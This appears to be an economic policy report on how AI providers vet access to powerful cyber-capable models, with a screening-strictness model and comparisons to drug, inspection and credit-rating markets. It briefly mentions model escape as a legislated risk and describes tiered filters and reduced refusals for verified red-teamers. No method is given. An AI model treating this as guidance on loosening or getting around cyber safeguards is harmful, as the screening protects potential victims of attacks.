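Anthropic limits how many people in an organisation may use the higher tiers, but states no limit on how many organisations it will admit. One firm's approval therefore doesn't take a place from another. Each applicant has to meet the standard and gains nothing by spending more than is needed to meet it.

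Approved firms can still earn rent under an open standard, but competition eliminates it. Suppose qualifying costs a firm $20,000 a year and each firm does ten tests a year. While approved firms can charge an extra $6,000 per test, a newcomer gains $60,000 for its $20,000, so more firms qualify and the price falls. Firms stop joining when the extra charge reaches $2,000 per test, which only covers the cost of qualifying. Clients still pay that $2,000, and much of it goes to the people who sell the proofs firms need to qualify.

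Firms compete for access again wherever something else is scarce. Anthropic has a limited number of reviewers, as the backlog for Red Team Access shows, and firms approved first earn the higher price until the others are approved. OpenAI chooses partners for its Daybreak services and guarantees no one a place. In such cases, applicants may gain by spending on contacts and presentation as well as on meeting the published conditions.

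### Lobbying for admission

Project Glasswing resembled Tullock's contest more closely than the current programme does, because it was invitation-only. Axios reported that security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure were "scrambling for access" during the two months of lobbying described earlier.

The lobbying may have helped bring about the June expansion, but Anthropic had also said that more defenders needed the model. No organisation has published what it spent, so nobody can compare that spending with the formula's prediction.

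Some of this lobbying was probably not rent-seeking. A power company that uses the model to find flaws in its own network wins no customers by getting access, while a security vendor may gain something to sell that its rivals can't offer. Lobbying for admission also tends to widen access. It would be clearer rent-seeking if admitted firms asked the provider to keep others out, or to raise the conditions after they had met them. None appears to have done so publicly by early December 2026, though such a request would more likely be private. A competition official with the power to demand documents should ask for correspondence between the provider and its admitted customers about other applicants.

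### Admission as a badge

Some firms have already advertised their verified status. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that ArmorCode, which sells software for ranking security weaknesses, had joined Anthropic's verification programme in August. Mark Lambert, its chief product officer, said that the access would give customers an accurate picture of risk instead of "another inflated list of findings". ArmorCode planned to use the models internally to build and test its product's AI features.

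The announcement described access to Anthropic's most advanced models. But Anthropic says that until October the programme covered Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. A customer who thought the announcement included Mythos was probably mistaken.

Tanium, a Glasswing partner, also uses its access in marketing. Such publicity earns a firm economic rent when it wins business without the firm doing better work. That depends on what customers think the access means. Approval for Defense Access is weak evidence of a firm's skill, because Anthropic requires no proof of skill at that level. It does require proof for Red Team Access, but a client could usually look that up directly. Anthropic could reduce the confusion by publicly stating, in plain terms, what each tier does and does not certify.

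Verified status loses value as more firms get it, so early members have a commercial reason to prefer that the program expand slowly, even if they never act on it.

### Sellers of certificates and identity checks

The conditions for entry create demand for other companies' products, from certificates and audits to background checks, phishing-resistant logins and device management.

Certifiers' gains from the gate are modest. If 1,000 small testing firms each bought two of the certificate courses priced earlier, OffSec would receive a one-time total of about $3.5 million, and many of those firms would have bought the courses anyway because clients ask for the certificates. Anthropic also accepts other proofs, so no certifier can raise its price far without losing applicants. If the gate required one specific accreditation, its seller would have much more power over prices.

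Identity checks are more concentrated, because Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona. But Persona sells to the providers, who can change supplier if the price rises. Applicants are harmed by its errors and cannot choose a different supplier.

Krueger's work on licences suggests that a certifier gains more from getting its certificate onto a provider's list than from improving its exam, so each entry on that list needs a reason. CREST is a membership body for security-testing companies, so established firms can influence a standard that newcomers may use to qualify.

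### Bootleggers, Baptists and AI companies

Providers earn money directly from gated models. Axios noted that selective access lets them sell their most powerful systems while they consider listing on the stock market. They could earn far more from a law that is harder for their rivals to follow.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how a law can win support both from people who believe in it and from people who profit from it. Baptists in the American South wanted liquor shops closed on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same law because it removed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists made the public argument, and the bootleggers needed only to support the politicians who accepted it. Yandle's account implies that a rule can't be judged just by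 whether its supporters are sincere or whether someone profits from it.

In AI, one company can fill both roles. Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices, and can do so more strongly when it leads. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If a commercial lead serves the safety mission, an outsider can't separate commercial motives from safety motives by studying what executives believe, and the text of the proposed rules is better evidence.

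### Anthropic's proposals

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

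Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
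- The danger had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would register with Commerce. A laboratory could pay them, provided that the fee did not depend on the result, and they would report imminent risks within 72 hours.
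- Federal law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft legislation unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, objected that the draft set no standards or licensing for evaluators and made a dangerous model harder to block. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the passage on state laws. On 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the language, that he had not read the document, and that his team had gone beyond its task.

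### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has accused Anthropic of this for months. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026) summarises his August claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which eliminates startups and open-source models. After the November essay, Sacks called the proposed duties fixed costs that large laboratories could absorb, especially when they sell a single family of models, and said the duties would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

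The arithmetic behind this complaint is sound. In August, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of its revenue on it, while a startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%. However, the complaint matters only if the law covers the startup.

Much of the dispute concerns how much computation in training should make a model count as frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the October draft set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs, a count of arithmetic operations. Sacks said that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. A fixed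 threshold also covers more companies each year, because computing gets cheaper.

Amodei had replied to the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, supports his claim. The law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But that threshold is ten times higher than the one Sacks criticised. Unless the October draft also exempted small companies by revenue, Sacks's objection to that clause was fair.

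Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals would apply to every frontier company, including Anthropic, which has adopted some of them voluntarily. This is good evidence against the crudest version of the charge, but a rule that binds everyone can still favour a company that already complies. For example, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would add little to its costs.

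The speed limits are harder to explain as regulatory capture. A laboratory that must wait up to 90 days before using its best model for further development loses part of its lead, while a startup without such a model loses nothing. Sacks's fixed-cost argument applies to audits and risk assessments, but hardly to this waiting period.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and safety groups supported AI provisions in Massachusetts that OpenAI and Google opposed. This opposition suggests that the provisions would burden large companies too, rather than mainly protect them from startups. It could also mean that the provisions would burden Anthropic less than its rivals.

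Sacks complained that the October draft covered too many companies, while the safety advocates complained that it required too little of those it covered. A law with both faults would favor large laboratories, because complying would be cheap for them but expensive for their smaller rivals. Legislators can avoid that result by raising the threshold and imposing stricter duties on companies above it.

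Other approaches could reduce the influence of the companies concerned. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, accepts the need for regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported in September that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Liability creates no licence for companies to compete for, but a small developer can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it deters a rich one.

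None of this had produced a federal law by early December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Amodei plans to lobby in person.

For verified access, the clause to watch for is a legal duty to check the identity of anyone who uses a dual-use capability. None of Amodei's five headings contains one. Developers can't check who downloads a model's published weights, so the duty would ban open-weight models with those capabilities, and firms refused verified access would lose their main substitute. The duty might still be justified, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. But it would also protect Anthropic and OpenAI from their cheapest competitors.

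### The single legal cannabis farm

American drug control has created at least one market with a single legal supplier. From 1968, the University of Mississippi grew all the cannabis that researchers in the United States could legally use, under contract to the federal government. The contract awarded in 2015 was worth up to about $69 million over five years.

Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to grow research cannabis. Scientists had complained about the quality and availability of the supply from the University of Mississippi. In 2007 an administrative law judge, Mary Ellen Bittner, found that the risk of diversion was minimal and recommended approval. The DEA rejected the recommendation in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the rejection in 2013.

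The DEA gave two main reasons. It said that a 1961 drug treaty required the government to control the supply, and that the existing supply and competition were adequate, since other growers could bid for the Mississippi contract. Such bidding is Tullock's contest for one place, and it still left researchers without a choice of suppliers.

In 2016 the DEA announced that it would accept more growers, but it approved none until 2021, partly because Justice Department lawyers concluded that its plan did not satisfy the treaty. A rule issued in December 2020 solved the problem by having the DEA buy each crop and resell it. The treaty did constrain the DEA, but it took 14 years from the judge's finding to adopt an arrangement that met it.

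Federal agencies were the main public defenders of the monopoly. The university profited from it, but there is little sign in the record that the university's lobbying kept Craker out. Official caution alone can therefore preserve a rent, and an assessor who finds no lobbying hasn't shown that a restriction is still necessary.

### Drug production quotas

The DEA also limits how much of each Schedule I and II drug companies may make. Every year it estimates the country's medical, research and export needs, sets a national total, and divides it among manufacturers. It defends the system as a way to prevent surplus drugs from reaching illegal buyers.

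A quota can create rent by keeping a drug scarce, but opioid manufacturers mostly gained from higher limits. The DEA raised its oxycodone quota by about 400% between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths rose, according to a 2019 review by the Justice Department's inspector general. The agency did not cut the quota sharply until 2017. That year West Virginia sued, arguing that the DEA had relied on what the industry expected to sell instead of what patients legitimately needed. In 2018 Congress required the agency to consider overdose deaths and abuse when setting opioid quotas.

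Stimulants for attention disorders drew the opposite complaint, with patients and some manufacturers blaming the quotas for a shortage in 2022 and 2023. The DEA and the Food and Drug Administration replied that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of what their quotas allowed in 2022, leaving roughly a billion doses unmade. Both sides could be partly right, because a national total can be generous while a particular manufacturer has too little.

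AI providers have set no comparable total, but their caps on users work like small quotas, limiting the damage from one compromised organisation. If a provider ever capped the number of organisations, it would have to decide whether to favour existing members, who would then have an interest in protecting their places.

### Tests that separate safety from rent

An access criterion that protects the public should predict misuse. The table shows what some of the conditions for Red Team Access could plausibly prevent, and who would profit from them even if they prevented nothing.

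| Condition | Misuse it could prevent | Who gains if it prevents none |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Abuse by a dishonest tester | Screening companies |
| Phishing-resistant login and controlled devices | Theft of an approved account | Sellers of security products |
| A year in business, for small firms without other proof | Access through newly created shell companies | Older testing firms |
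| Offensive security certificates | False claims to be a professional tester | Certifiers and their existing members |

Certificates have the weakest direct link to reducing harm, because a skilled tester can do more harm than an unskilled one. They may still help the provider recognise a genuine professional.

Providers could check these links against their monitoring data, but serious misuse is rare. If 0.1% of members who meet a condition misuse the model, compared with 0.2% of those who don't, a standard statistical test would need about 23,500 members in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An offensive tier is unlikely to have that many members, so a provider would have to study more common warning signs, such as blocked requests or stolen credentials. It would also need to admit some applicants who narrowly fail the condition, and monitor them more closely,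 because it gets no usage data from applicants it refuses.

An assessor should then ask who wrote the criteria. Singh warned in the spring that best practices developed by Glasswing's partners could become industry standards that keep others out. The October criteria reduce that concern because they mostly rely on outside standards, such as ISO 27001. But the provider is still an insider wherever it sells a competing product. EconoTimes mentions that Anthropic limits what Fable 5 will do in frontier AI development, where many of the people it blocks may be building rival models. Such a limit would be easier to trust if independent reviewers had access to the evidence.

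A safety gate should open when the risk falls and tighten when it rises. The cannabis monopoly failed to do the first, and the oxycodone quota failed to do the second. Anthropic widened access during 2026, but its reasons for keeping each filter need rechecking now that an open-weight model has matched Mythos 5 on some attack tests. Older models are a good place to start. Before October the verification programme covered Opus 5 and two earlier Opus versions, but the current tiers start with Opus 5.5. If Anthropic still blocks the same security work on the older models, it should be able to name the harm those filters prevent.

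## Whether competition among providers loosens or tightens screening

When Anthropic refuses an applicant, it gives up a fee that OpenAI may collect instead. Earlier sections counted this choice of suppliers as a protection for honest firms, which can try one provider if the other turns them away. But it may also tempt a provider to ask fewer questions or approve people it would otherwise refuse. Whether competition loosens or tightens screening depends on how much business a strict provider loses and how much it pays when a customer does harm.

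### A model of the choice

Suppose a provider picks a strictness s between 0, where it checks nobody, and 1, where it makes every check it can. Its rival picks a strictness t. The provider's profit is

profit = m·D(s, t) − c(s) − L·h(s)

Some letters from earlier formulas have new meanings here.

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect of stricter screening |
|---|---|---|
| m | Profit margin on each customer | None |
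| D | Number of customers | Falls, and falls further if the rival is more lenient |
| c | Cost of screening | Rises |
| h | Expected harm from customers' misuse, in dollars | Falls |
| L | Penalty the provider bears per dollar of harm, through fines, lawsuits, lost sales or government orders | None |

The provider keeps tightening until a little more strictness no longer raises profit. At that point the derivative of profit with respect to s is zero:

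m·D′(s) − c′(s) − L·h′(s) = 0

Both D′ and h′ are negative, because stricter screening reduces customers and harm. Moving terms across gives a condition that is easier to read:

L·(−h′(s)) = m·(−D′(s)) + c′(s)

The left side is the penalty a provider avoids by screening slightly more strictly, and the right side is what that costs in lost margin and extra checking. Providers therefore screen more strictly when L is larger and less strictly when customers leave more readily.

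Competition makes customers more likely to leave a provider over its screening. Customers who could pass the checks but dislike them will fill in the forms if there is only one provider, but if there is a rival that asks for less, they can switch to it and may take their ordinary AI work with them. Refusing a customer loses the provider that customer's fee whether or not it has a rival.

But competition also lowers prices. With thinner margins, a provider loses less money on each customer it turns away, so it has less reason to bend its screening rules. It also has less future profit to lose in a scandal, however, which makes it less cautious.

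An example with invented figures shows the size these effects can have. Let the margin m be $10,000 a year and

- D = 1,000 × [1 − 0.2·s + b·(t − s)], where b measures how readily customers move to a more lenient rival
- c = $1 million × s²
- h = $50 million × (1 − s)²

The first-order condition then gives

s = (100·L − 2 − 10·b) ÷ (100·L + 2)

| Provider's situation | b | L | Strictness chosen | Expected harm per year |
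|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, bears 10% of the harm | 0 | 0.1 | 0.67 | $5.6 million |
| Rival, bears 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | $28.1 million |
| Rival, bears 10%, margin halved by a price war | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.54 | $10.5 million |
| Rival, bears 30% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.72 | $4.0 million |
| Rival, bears all of it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | $0.4 million |

In this example, the harm from each provider's customers rises fivefold when a rival enters the market, and tripling the penalty brings it below its original level. If L falls below 0.07, a provider with a rival doesn't screen at all.

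### Why both providers end up too lax

When a criminal locks a hospital's records, the provider counts only the share L of the hospital's losses that it must pay, because the hospital is not a party to the sale. Society bears all of the harm, and it loses nothing when a customer moves from one provider to the other. The best strictness for society is therefore found by setting L to 1 and b to 0, which gives 0.96, stricter than any row in the table.

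The providers do badly too. With L at 0.1 and a strictness of 0.25, each earns about $6.6 million. If both moved to 0.67, each would earn about $7.7 million, because they would pay fewer penalties and neither would lose customers to the other. Both would therefore gain from a common standard, but a provider that moved alone would earn only $5.6 million.

A high penalty can also make a provider too strict, because the provider ignores what a refused customer would have gained beyond the fee. If access were worth five times the provider's margin, the best strictness would be 0.88, but a provider that paid for all the harm would choose 0.91.

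A second provider adds some risk even when it screens as strictly as the first. In the first section's example, a check turned away 95% of malicious applicants. If two providers each run such a check and make unrelated mistakes, nearly 10% of malicious applicants who try both will gain access to at least one. Sharing information about refusals would reduce that figure, but it would also spread one provider's mistaken refusal of an honest firm to the other.

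### Vehicle inspections

Cars that pollute too much should fail inspection, but their drivers want them to pass, and the pollution harms the public. New York State licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010.

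Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the garage the next year, costing it repair work as well as the test fee. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93%. This effect is small, equal to passing about one more of every 100 cars that should fail.

Comparisons between types of garages and cars fit the model closely. Garages that tested only their own company's or agency's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when competitors were nearby. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, which had few loyal customers, were more lenient than established ones. The risk of losing a licence was low, as the state revoked or suspended the licences of about 1.5% of garages in 2010.

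Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test cars in each area. They compared pass rates before and after a new company entered, using more than 15 million inspections of older cars. Entry made existing stations nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass a car. The pass rate on the emissions test rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many cars. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in the areas that gained a competitor.

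The effect in Chile was strongest where a monopoly ended, and later entrants added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, because most garages there already had competitors. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new station opened, which suggests that incumbents were building a reputation for easy passes.

By this evidence, going from one provider to two matters more than going from two to five. For gated cyber models, a second provider appeared within a week of Project Glasswing's launch. But pollution is hard to trace to one garage, whereas an AI provider that logs requests can often trace an attack to an account, so L may be higher for AI providers than for garages.

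### Doctors and pharmacies

Opioid painkillers provide evidence on customers who seek a dangerous product rather than a certificate. In *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing*, Currie, Li and Schnell (2023) studied American states that let nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) prescribe controlled drugs without a doctor's involvement. The change immediately gave general practitioners new competitors. The main estimates compare 11 states that changed their laws between 2009 and 2015 with other states.

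General practitioners wrote 8.9% more opioid prescriptions per 1,000 people after the change, though this increase is only borderline statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that they prescribed opioids together with benzodiazepines, a dangerous combination, 14.4% more often. Prescribing did not change among doctors in specialties that did not compete with nurses, or for uncontrolled drugs. Deaths involving prescription opioids rose by 21.8%, although some of that increase may come from the nurses' own prescribing.

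The extra prescriptions were also riskier: Currie and colleagues estimate about one death for every 4,000 of them, compared with one for every 16,000 prescriptions nationwide in 2012. A provider that relaxes its screening should expect the same pattern, because it would be admitting applicants it previously had doubts about. Its average misuse rate would understate the risk of admitting them.

In their theory, which closely resembles the model above, a doctor weighs having more patients against the satisfaction of treating each one as the doctor thinks best. Competition moves doctors towards what the patients who switch most readily want, and those patients do not always want more treatment. For example, Caesarean sections fell when midwives gained more freedom to compete with obstetricians. Similarly, an AI provider would lose fewer customers by tightening its vetting if those customers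 valued strictness, perhaps because passing a strict check impresses their own clients.

Pharmacies must also refuse prescriptions that look improper. Janssen and Zhang (2023), in *Retail pharmacies and drug diversion during the opioid epidemic*, compared independent pharmacies with chains. The independents dispensed 39.1% more opioids and 60.5% more OxyContin, a strong and widely misused painkiller. Opioid dispensing fell at independent pharmacies after chains bought them, so location alone can't explain the gap.

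In 2010, the manufacturer made OxyContin harder to abuse without changing its medical value. This should have reduced sales for misuse but not for medical use, so the change in sales helps separate the two. By this test, at least a third of the gap in OxyContin sales came from non-medical demand.

The pharmacies provide better evidence about L than about rivalry. An earlier draft of Janssen and Zhang's *Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic* (2020) found that one more competitor within a mile raised an independent pharmacy's OxyContin dispensing by only about 0.6% of the average pharmacy's monthly amount. Small chains behaved much like independents, which suggests that a company with fewer shops has less to lose if regulators catch it. The gap between independents and chains also shrank by about 15% in states that required pharmacists to check a shared record of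 each patient's prescriptions, so some of the leniency came from missing information.

### Credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely the companies are to repay. The companies want high ratings, while investors, who don't pay for the ratings, want accurate ones. For most of the twentieth century, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business. Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry then rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, with faster growth in some industries than in others.

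Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch had different market shares. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, gave higher ratings. Those ratings also matched bonds' market prices less well and predicted default less accurately. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with a speculative (low) rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a high rating. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

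One explanation is that a rating agency stays honest to protect its future profits, which competition shrinks. Defaults are rare and may come years after a rating, so a careless agency can go unpunished for a long time. Serious misuse of a gated model is also rare, and outsiders seldom learn which account a criminal used. If damage to its reputation is the main penalty a provider faces, competition may lower L as well as draw customers away.

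Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding in *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch’s Market Share on Credit Ratings*. They found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown in industries that would have earned higher ratings anyway. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 shares alone. Since the two papers handle this problem differently, ratings are weaker evidence than vehicle inspections, where researchers could observe entry directly.

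For government bond ratings, the effect of competition depended on which rival gained share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. The agencies' tendency to win business with generous ratings weakened when regulators put more pressure on them.

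After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised credit rating agencies' legal liability, they issued lower ratings and more false warnings without becoming more accurate. An AI provider facing a larger penalty could likewise refuse more honest applicants without catching more dishonest ones. To tell them apart, it needs better evidence about applicants as well as a stronger incentive.

### Drug distributors

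Even if competition loosens checks, a market with few sellers is not necessarily safer. Three companies dominated the wholesale supply of opioids to American pharmacies, yet screening was still inadequate, even though wholesalers had a legal duty to report suspicious orders.

Drug distributors filled opioid orders that were easy to recognize as unusual. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Combating the Opioid Epidemic* (2018), they sent West Virginia more than 700 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills between 2007 and 2012, or 433 for every resident. One pharmacy in Kermit, a town of about 400 people, received nearly 9 million opioid pills in two years. Another, in Oceana, received 600 times as much oxycodone as a chain pharmacy eight blocks away.

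The penalties were small at first. In 2017 McKesson, one of the three, agreed to pay a record $150 million for failing to report suspicious orders, according to the DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* (2017). That was less than a tenth of the company's profit for a year. Larger payments came later. PBS's *Wholesale drug distributor that failed to flag suspicious opioid orders* puts the three companies' federal fines and penalties at more than $1 billion, and their nationwide settlement at $21 billion over 18 years. In the model, a penalty imposed a decade late, after the managers responsible have moved on, has the same effect as a low L.

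PBS reports that Morris & Dickson, a much smaller distributor than the three largest, lost its licence for similar failures after a delay of several years. AmerisourceBergen's *Understanding ARCOS data* (2019), which defends that company's record, says the big three held 85% of the market for prescription medicines but shipped only 44% of the opioids. Six companies shipped 75% of the opioids. These figures don't show that small distributors were laxer, because the six companies included large retail chains that supplied their own pharmacies.

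### Standards that sellers keep together

Companies that make DNA to order have maintained a voluntary screening standard since 2009, when several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members compare each ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens, check the customer's identity, and send doubtful orders to a human expert. The consortium has said its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

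In 2009 two groups of companies proposed competing rules. The standard could have been weaker, because one proposal relied on a faster automatic check without expert review, but the consortium's protocol kept the experts. All the main sellers adopted the stricter rule at about the same time, an outcome the two providers in the example could not reach alone.

Several conditions made it easier. Most orders raise no concern, so a university or drug company loses little by buying from a seller that screens. The US government published guidance in 2010 describing careful conduct for sellers. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from sellers that screen. Under such a rule, stricter screening attracts customers, so D′ is positive and competition tightens screening. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the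 framework, so sellers could not count on that advantage.

Cost is the main strain on the standard. DNA keeps getting cheaper but expert time does not, so screening takes up a growing share of the price. Membership is voluntary, and members publish little about how many orders they refuse. The group's survival shows that the standard has lasted, but not how strictly each member applies it.

Sellers can also agree on a low standard. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. Outsiders would need to judge whether a joint standard for AI screening is strict enough, and an agreement between rivals would also raise antitrust questions.

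### OpenAI and Anthropic since April

The two companies disagreed publicly about access from the start, as OpenAI's April remark about picking winners and losers showed. On 30 April OpenAI restricted its own cyber model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa, which cites a TechCrunch report that described the move as a reversal. Axios had reported at the launch that only vetted users would get the model at first, so the change was smaller than that description suggests.

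Anthropic was meanwhile tightening access for the general public. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, had filters that block risky security requests and a form for defenders to request an exemption. Anthropic said it would use lessons from those filters to prepare for a broad release of its stronger Mythos models. By the end of April, both companies were using filters for everyone and verification for defenders.

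Later changes mostly followed the same pattern, with more people able to apply and stricter conditions for the strongest capabilities.

| Date (2026) | Change | Who can apply or use it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI adds tiers to its trusted access programme | More | Stricter at the top |
| June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Glasswing | More | Still by selection |
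| September | OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys | Same | Stricter |
| October | Anthropic opens three tiers to applicants | More | Stricter at the top |
| By 30 November | OpenAI reserves reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra for Daybreak Red | Fewer than for GPT-6 Sol | Stricter |
| 15 December | Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login | Same | Stricter |

The fifth row follows the pattern of the Daybreak tiers described earlier, in which OpenAI requires stricter approval for stronger models. Reduced refusals stay off after approval until an administrator enables them for chosen users or projects, and the request itself must use them. OpenAI still honours existing approvals for GPT-5.5-Cyber but plans to remove an older preview version from its API in February 2027.

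This record shows little sign of a race to the bottom. Some changes made entry easier, such as OpenAI letting some applicants try again, but neither company appears to have publicly dropped a check because the other lacked it.

Several explanations fit. The penalty for weak screening may be high. The US order of June 2026 took Anthropic's newest models off the market, and the company returned with a stricter filter. Customers may also find it hard to switch, because a firm that leaves one provider needs the other's approval. Or both companies may have learned the same facts about the danger, in which case rivalry had no part in their decisions.

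Demand may also exceed what the companies can review and serve. Anthropic, for example, has a backlog for Red Team Access. A provider with a queue loses almost nothing by refusing an applicant, since another is waiting, so D′ in the model is close to zero. The pressure to relax screening would then begin only when the queue clears. The stricter rules of 2026 may therefore not be the normal result of competition.

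Verified individuals can use Anthropic's strongest cyber model for defensive work, but not OpenAI's. If individuals moved easily between providers, OpenAI would be under pressure to offer the same access. It hasn't done so, which suggests that individuals bring in little revenue or that OpenAI thinks the risk outweighs the revenue.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies have said in writing that their rivals' actions can affect their own precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to say it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In the model, this amounts to announcing that s depends on t.

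Under the clause, OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit how far a rival's looser safeguards could spread, and the announcement would let outsiders see any loosening. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. It does not appear to have publicly used the clause by early December 2026.

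In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others went ahead. The provider in the example that would lose $1 million a year by tightening alone is in the same position, although Anthropic described the loss as one of safety rather than profit.

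Nine months later, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models anyway, so its conduct in November was stricter than its written commitments required. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, so a rival deciding whether to hold back can rely on the pause less than on a binding promise.

Both documents cover training, release and safeguards for whole AI models, not the screening of individual applicants, so they are indirect evidence about screening. They do show that both companies see acting alone as a disadvantage, which is the central assumption of the model.

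### Competitors without a gate

Developers of open-weight models don't screen who uses them, and people harmed by those models may be unable to hold the developers accountable. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, competes with the gated models, and Taboga describes it as close to the frontier at release.

Opioid controls show two ways in which suppliers that don't screen buyers can weaken the screening done by others. Burton and Churchill found that after states passed laws against "pill mills", clinics that prescribe opioids carelessly, pharmacy sales fell in those states, most of all in highly competitive areas, but rose across the border in states without such laws. Gui, Qin and Xiao (2025) found in *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion* that aggressive crackdowns on pharmacies drove many non-medical users to the black market, which may have led to the rise of more dangerous drugs such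 as heroin and fentanyl.

A strict provider therefore prevents less harm than its own records suggest, because some of the people it refuses will get a similar capability elsewhere. The model's h(s) counts only harm done by the provider's own customers. As substitutes improve, strict screening benefits society less and loses the provider more customers. Both changes favour looser screening, but only the smaller benefit to society is a good reason for it.

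Competition from open-weight models has not yet visibly loosened screening at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their strongest models remain ahead of the open ones, which gives customers a reason to accept the checks, and their rules for the newest models kept tightening after Kimi K3 appeared. Older models will be the better test, because open-weight models already match them on some tasks and the providers could relax checks on them at little risk.

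### Which conditions each market meets

| Case | How easily customers could leave | What lax screening cost the seller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | Very easily, to a garage two blocks away | Small risk of losing a licence | Slightly looser with each rival |
| Chilean vehicle inspections | Easily, once a second company opened | Possible loss of the concession | Much looser when a monopoly ended |
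| General practitioners | More easily, once nurses could prescribe | Little, as far as the study shows | Looser |
| Independent pharmacies | Easily | Less than a large chain would pay | Looser, mainly because of ownership |
| Credit ratings | Issuers gained a third agency | Slow damage to reputation | Looser in one study, unchanged in another |
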